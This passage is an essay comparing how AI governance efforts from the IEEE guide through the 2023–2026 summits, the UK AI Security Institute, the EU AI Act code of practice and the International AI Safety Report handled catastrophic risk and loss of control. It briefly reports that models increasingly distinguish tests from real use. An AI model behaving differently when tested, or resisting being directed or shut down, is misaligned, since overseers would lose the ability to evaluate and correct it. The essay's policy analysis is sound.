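*Ethically Aligned Design* has a documented link to the European guidelines, but not through its AGI chapter. The High-Level Expert Group took its draft principles from AI4People, a project led by Floridi that had surveyed and condensed existing lists of principles. One of those lists was the general principles in the IEEE's 2017 draft, which do not mention superintelligence. Raja Chatila, who chaired the IEEE Global Initiative, co-wrote the AI4People paper and was also a member of the European group.

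AI4People also surveyed the Asilomar principles, five of which are about longer-term issues. Its own principles are beneficence, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice and "explicability", which combines transparency and accountability. Avoiding harm covers catastrophes and data leaks without distinguishing between them. When people merge lists by looking for what they share, they tend to fold an item that appears on only one or two into a broader heading, however important it is.

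No evidence has turned up that the IEEE's guide influenced the later efforts below. They parallel its history, but the IEEE cannot take credit or blame for them.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

By 2023 governments had taken up the subject. Britain invited 27 other countries and the European Union to Bletchley Park in November 2023 and limited the main agenda to "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models. The participants, including the United States and China, warned in the Bletchley Declaration of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They attributed part of the danger to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is close to what the IEEE's AGI committee had meant by alignment.

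The declaration also covered bias, privacy, fairness and human rights, which shows that a text can address both kinds of risk without being vague about the worst one. It differed from the IEEE's drafts in emphasis. The British government had called the meeting to address severe risks, and present harms were secondary.

That choice drew complaints from the other side. More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and experts wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that his summit marginalised the workers and communities that AI affected most. Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, said in London that week that losing health cover because of a faulty algorithm is existential for an elderly patient. She was right about what matters to the patient, but she gave "existential" a second meaning, much as the IEEE's drafts did with "alignment". Fixing every faulty benefits system would still leave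 a government without a plan for a model it could not switch off.

The declaration was not binding. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific but still voluntary promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company could choose its own. The summit's official themes were safety, innovation and inclusivity, so the agenda had already begun to widen.

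France widened the summit agenda much further. The AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 had five themes: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. About 60 countries signed the closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which does not contain the word "catastrophic". The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits' work on safety and noted the companies' promises, then turned to information integrity and transparency.

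Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity and wanted more urgency about AI's risks and the economic disruption ahead. Anthropic builds AI and had a commercial interest in how governments regulated it, but people with no such interest made the same complaint. Britain refused to sign the summit's statement, partly because it thought the text did too little on national security. The United States also refused, for nearly the opposite reason. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety.

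One argument for France's approach is that it drew in more countries, with twice as many signing the Paris statement as the Bletchley Declaration. A government with no AI laboratory can do little about loss of control, but it has to decide how to train workers and whether its power grid can supply a data centre. If such governments come for the subjects that affect them now, they may be present when the discussion turns to more extreme ones. This is the legitimacy reading applied to diplomacy. It works only if the extreme subjects stay on the agenda, and the Paris statement hardly covered them.

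India, which had co-chaired the Paris meeting, held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. The organisers announced three guiding themes (people, planet and progress) and seven working groups. One group was on safe and trusted AI, a heading broad enough to include both superintelligence and unreliable medical software. The others' subjects included skills, inclusion and access to computing power. These were reasonable priorities for the first summit of the series in a developing country, because India's farmers and small firms have more to gain from affordable AI services than from another declaration about models that a few foreign companies build.

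Among these later efforts, the summits are the strongest evidence of dilution, because they began with catastrophic risk and gave it less room as new subjects were added. But a US government that disliked the language of AI safety also took office three weeks before the Paris summit, and France wanted investment in its own AI companies. Even a summit on frontier AI alone might have produced a weaker text in those circumstances.

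### When bias lost its place

Three days after the Paris summit ended, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Sunak had launched the institute at the time of Bletchley to test the most capable models. Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the next government, said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The government added that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

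In this case the narrower remit kept catastrophic risk and dropped a central subject of AI ethics. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected that the government had explicitly cut bias from the remit. But a staff of a few hundred with scarce technical skills cannot test for everything. British regulators already dealt with discrimination, whereas no other public body in the country was testing whether models could help to make a weapon.

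After the name change, the institute still addressed the risk of a model escaping control with nobody's help, though "security" could have meant only threats from hostile states and criminals. In July 2025 it announced the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. That was the AGI committee's subject, and the new name did no obvious harm to work on it.

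The institute can publish what it finds, but it cannot stop a company from releasing a model. Developers give it access by agreement.

### Four risks with duties attached

The EU went furthest. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", track serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

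In the Act's preamble, legislators described some of the risks in the words of the Bletchley Declaration, including the whole phrase about unintended issues of control. The phrase is unusual enough that its appearance in both texts is good evidence of copying. The Act contains no such phrase from the AGI chapter.

A code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet the Act's duties. Independent experts wrote it, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. One of its three chapters, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk, and requires companies to assess four risks in every case:

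- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which the IEEE's committee had called a failure of corrigibility. The committee had presented corrigibility as a goal, whereas under the code, companies estimate the risk of losing it, show their evidence to a regulator, and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. This avoids treating an unsolved research problem as solved. It also goes beyond the review boards that the committee recommended, which had no power to halt a project. But companies still propose their own criteria for acceptable risk, so the code's effectiveness depends heavily on how closely the regulator checks those criteria.

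Other harms became less prominent in later drafts. The first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination on its main list of systemic risks. The third draft moved it to a list of additional risks that companies could consider. The European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, was among the critics who objected that this made fundamental rights nearly optional. The final code requires companies to consider threats to those rights when they look for further systemic risks, but it gives no specific threat to them the same standing as the four main risks.

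The writers had a reasonable defence. Under the Act, a systemic risk has to come from the capabilities of the most advanced models, whereas even a simple program can discriminate against loan applicants. The Act has separate rules for AI in lending and recruitment, and Europe has laws against discrimination that apply whatever tool is used. But those rules mostly cover particular uses. If a bias in one model affects thousands of products that other companies build on it, the model's developer may be the only one able to fix it.

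xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the chapter on safety and security but declined those on transparency and copyright. This is the reverse of the dilution reading, in which a company could use a mixed document to adopt the convenient parts and ignore the part on extreme risks. Meta refused to sign any of the chapters, but the Act still applies to it.

### A report on both kinds of risk

The participants at Bletchley also asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead a scientific review of the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, which appeared in February 2026, shortly before the summit in New Delhi.

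The report divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects. It puts loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability, and job losses under systemic effects. Its sections share a layout, as the chapters of *Ethically Aligned Design* do, and cover the evidence, the gaps in it and the difficulties for policymakers. This layout is better suited to an unsolved problem, because the report can state that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is without having to make a recommendation from that disagreement.

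Bengio and his colleagues reported that models had become better at telling tests from real use, which makes safety tests less reliable. This finding bears directly on corrigibility. The IEEE's committee could have raised the problem only as a theoretical worry.

The second edition was also narrower. The first, in January 2025, had sections on 13 risks, including bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition had sections on eight risks, and those four no longer had their own. Loss of control went from one section in 13 to one in eight. Bengio's team made room for catastrophic risk partly by covering less of AI ethics, so the report is now a less complete example of joining the two.

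It makes no policy recommendations and binds nobody. Governments can use it to justify rules, or ignore it.

### The efforts compared

| Effort | Who set the scope | What became of catastrophic risk | Did it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ethically Aligned Design*, 2016–2019 | volunteer committees, then IEEE reviewers | a chapter in both drafts, none in the final edition | no |
| EU ethics guidelines, 2019 | 52 experts, by consensus | cut to a short paragraph, with AGI in a footnote | no |
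| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | British government | named as a main concern | no |
| Paris statement, 2025 | French government | absent, apart from praise for earlier summits | no |
| New Delhi summit, 2026 | Indian government | no theme of its own, within one working group of seven at most | no |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | British government | kept, while bias lost its place | no |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | the AI Act, then independent experts | four severe risks named, including loss of control | yes, through the Act |
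| *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | governments, then Bengio's team | kept, in a narrower report | no |

### What kept the subject in

Specialists seem to need control over the final text to keep catastrophic risk in it, and a team inside a larger project seldom has that control. The IEEE had a committee on AGI, and the European group had Metzinger and his allies, but both needed the approval of colleagues who doubted that the subject was real. The British institute and Bengio's team also had specialists, and they could publish their own work.

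Evidence from current models helped make catastrophic risk a respectable subject. In 2018 the European experts could describe self-improving AGI only as a distant speculation, but by 2025 the code could call for a company to test for its early signs. Yet the Asilomar and Beijing principles had included long-term risk before such evidence existed. The Paris statement omitted it when there was more evidence than ever. Bengio's team had published the first edition of its report less than two weeks before the Paris summit opened.

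Political timing explains the summits better. Bletchley was held in the year that well-known researchers and company heads signed a public warning about extinction, and Paris at the height of a race for investment. But timing does not explain the code, which came out five months after Paris, in the same political climate, and still had loss of control on its short list. By then the duty to deal with systemic risk was already law. Governments can drop a concern from a summit by not mentioning it, but to drop a legal duty they have to repeal or amend it publicly, over its supporters' objections.

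A named duty therefore looks like the best protection once somebody has secured one, though this doesn't explain how anyone secures one. Eight cases are too few to settle the matter, because four factors, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, so at least half of the combinations have no example here.

The later efforts that kept catastrophic risk are also not independent, because they all have some connection with the Bletchley meeting, where the host had made severe risk the main subject before drafting began. Britain launched its institute there, governments commissioned Bengio's report there, and European legislators borrowed the meeting declaration's words for the Act behind the code. These four efforts may therefore be closer to one success than to four.
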